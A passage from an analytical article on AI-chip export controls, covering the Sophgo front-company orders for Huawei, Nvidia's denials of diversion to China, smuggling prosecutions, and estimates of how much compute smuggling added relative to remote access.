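The lack of other known cases offers little reassurance, because nobody had been checking systematically. The known case was found because TechInsights happened to buy a Huawei card, open it and recognise the maker of the die. That was possible only because Huawei's processor was on sale and important enough for a laboratory to spend money on it. A chip from a less famous designer, or one that a company uses only in its own data centers, might never reach a laboratory.

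If few front-company orders come to light, finding one does little to show whether there was one order or eight. Suppose each order has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, the rate Epoch AI assumes for smuggling. The chance of finding exactly one is 25 percent if there was one order, 42 percent if there were four, and 27 percent if there were eight. If the chance of discovery were three in four, a single order would be twice as likely as two to produce exactly one discovery.

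The chance of detection is probably high for large AI processors from Huawei, because American officials and several laboratories study them. A second order as large as Sophgo's would also be hard to hide in the production figures. Huawei needed between 2 and 3 million dies for its output in 2024 and 2025, which the Sophgo orders and SMIC could supply. Several million more dies would have had to sit in storage, because Huawei lacked the memory to use them.

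It is therefore fairly unlikely that another company ordered AI processors for Huawei on Sophgo's scale in those years. Smaller orders are much harder to rule out, as are orders for switches and ordinary server processors, or orders for other restricted companies. TSMC could look for these by comparing its customers' designs with restricted companies' chips, where its contracts allow, but it is not obliged to publish what it finds.

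### The sceptics' case

For years, Nvidia publicly maintained that no AI chips were being diverted into China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. Grunewald notes that Huang had made similar statements while lobbying to sell more chips in China.

Huang's claim that there was no evidence at all of chips being diverted to China has not held up. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China in April and May 2025, the same weeks Huang was speaking, and one defendant in the case has since pleaded guilty. Epoch AI reports that a plea deal in the separate Hao Global case covers 1,776 Nvidia processors that investigators believe reached China. Neither case shows that Huang knew about the shipments at the time, and 1,776 chips is a tiny number for Nvidia.

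More recently, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report. Nanos and colleagues, who cite the report, take the instruction as a sign that Nvidia knows how risky the shipments are. The instruction could equally be a cautious response to the November rule, which requires licences for such shipments.

Sceptics have better arguments about scale and legality. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the Malaysian data centers serving Chinese companies were mostly part of a system that the US government chose. The evidence largely supports him, since remote access probably supplied more computing power than smuggling, and BIS itself had advised that cloud computing fell outside its rules. An estimate that combines remote access with smuggling can therefore make smuggling seem more extensive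 than it is.

Each new case can also shift the smuggling estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public. Any one case might turn out smaller than prosecutors allege, but new cases have so far mostly raised the estimates, and a model that included only proven smuggling would miss nearly everything smugglers managed to hide.

There is also some doubt about how useful the chips are. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters harder to keep running, though other engineers may be able to repair the chips. ChinaTalk suggests, less convincingly, that delays on long-distance connections prevent Chinese companies from using overseas data centers for large-scale training. The chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data center, and developers in China only have to send instructions and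 receive results. A reader made much the same objection and suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

The controls have still left China far behind in the chips it owns. King puts China's projected computing power for 2026, excluding what it rents, at less than 5 percent of America's. Even if smuggling were twice Epoch AI's median estimate, it would add only another 660,000 H100e, about 3 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That would still be a large addition for the Chinese companies that received the chips.
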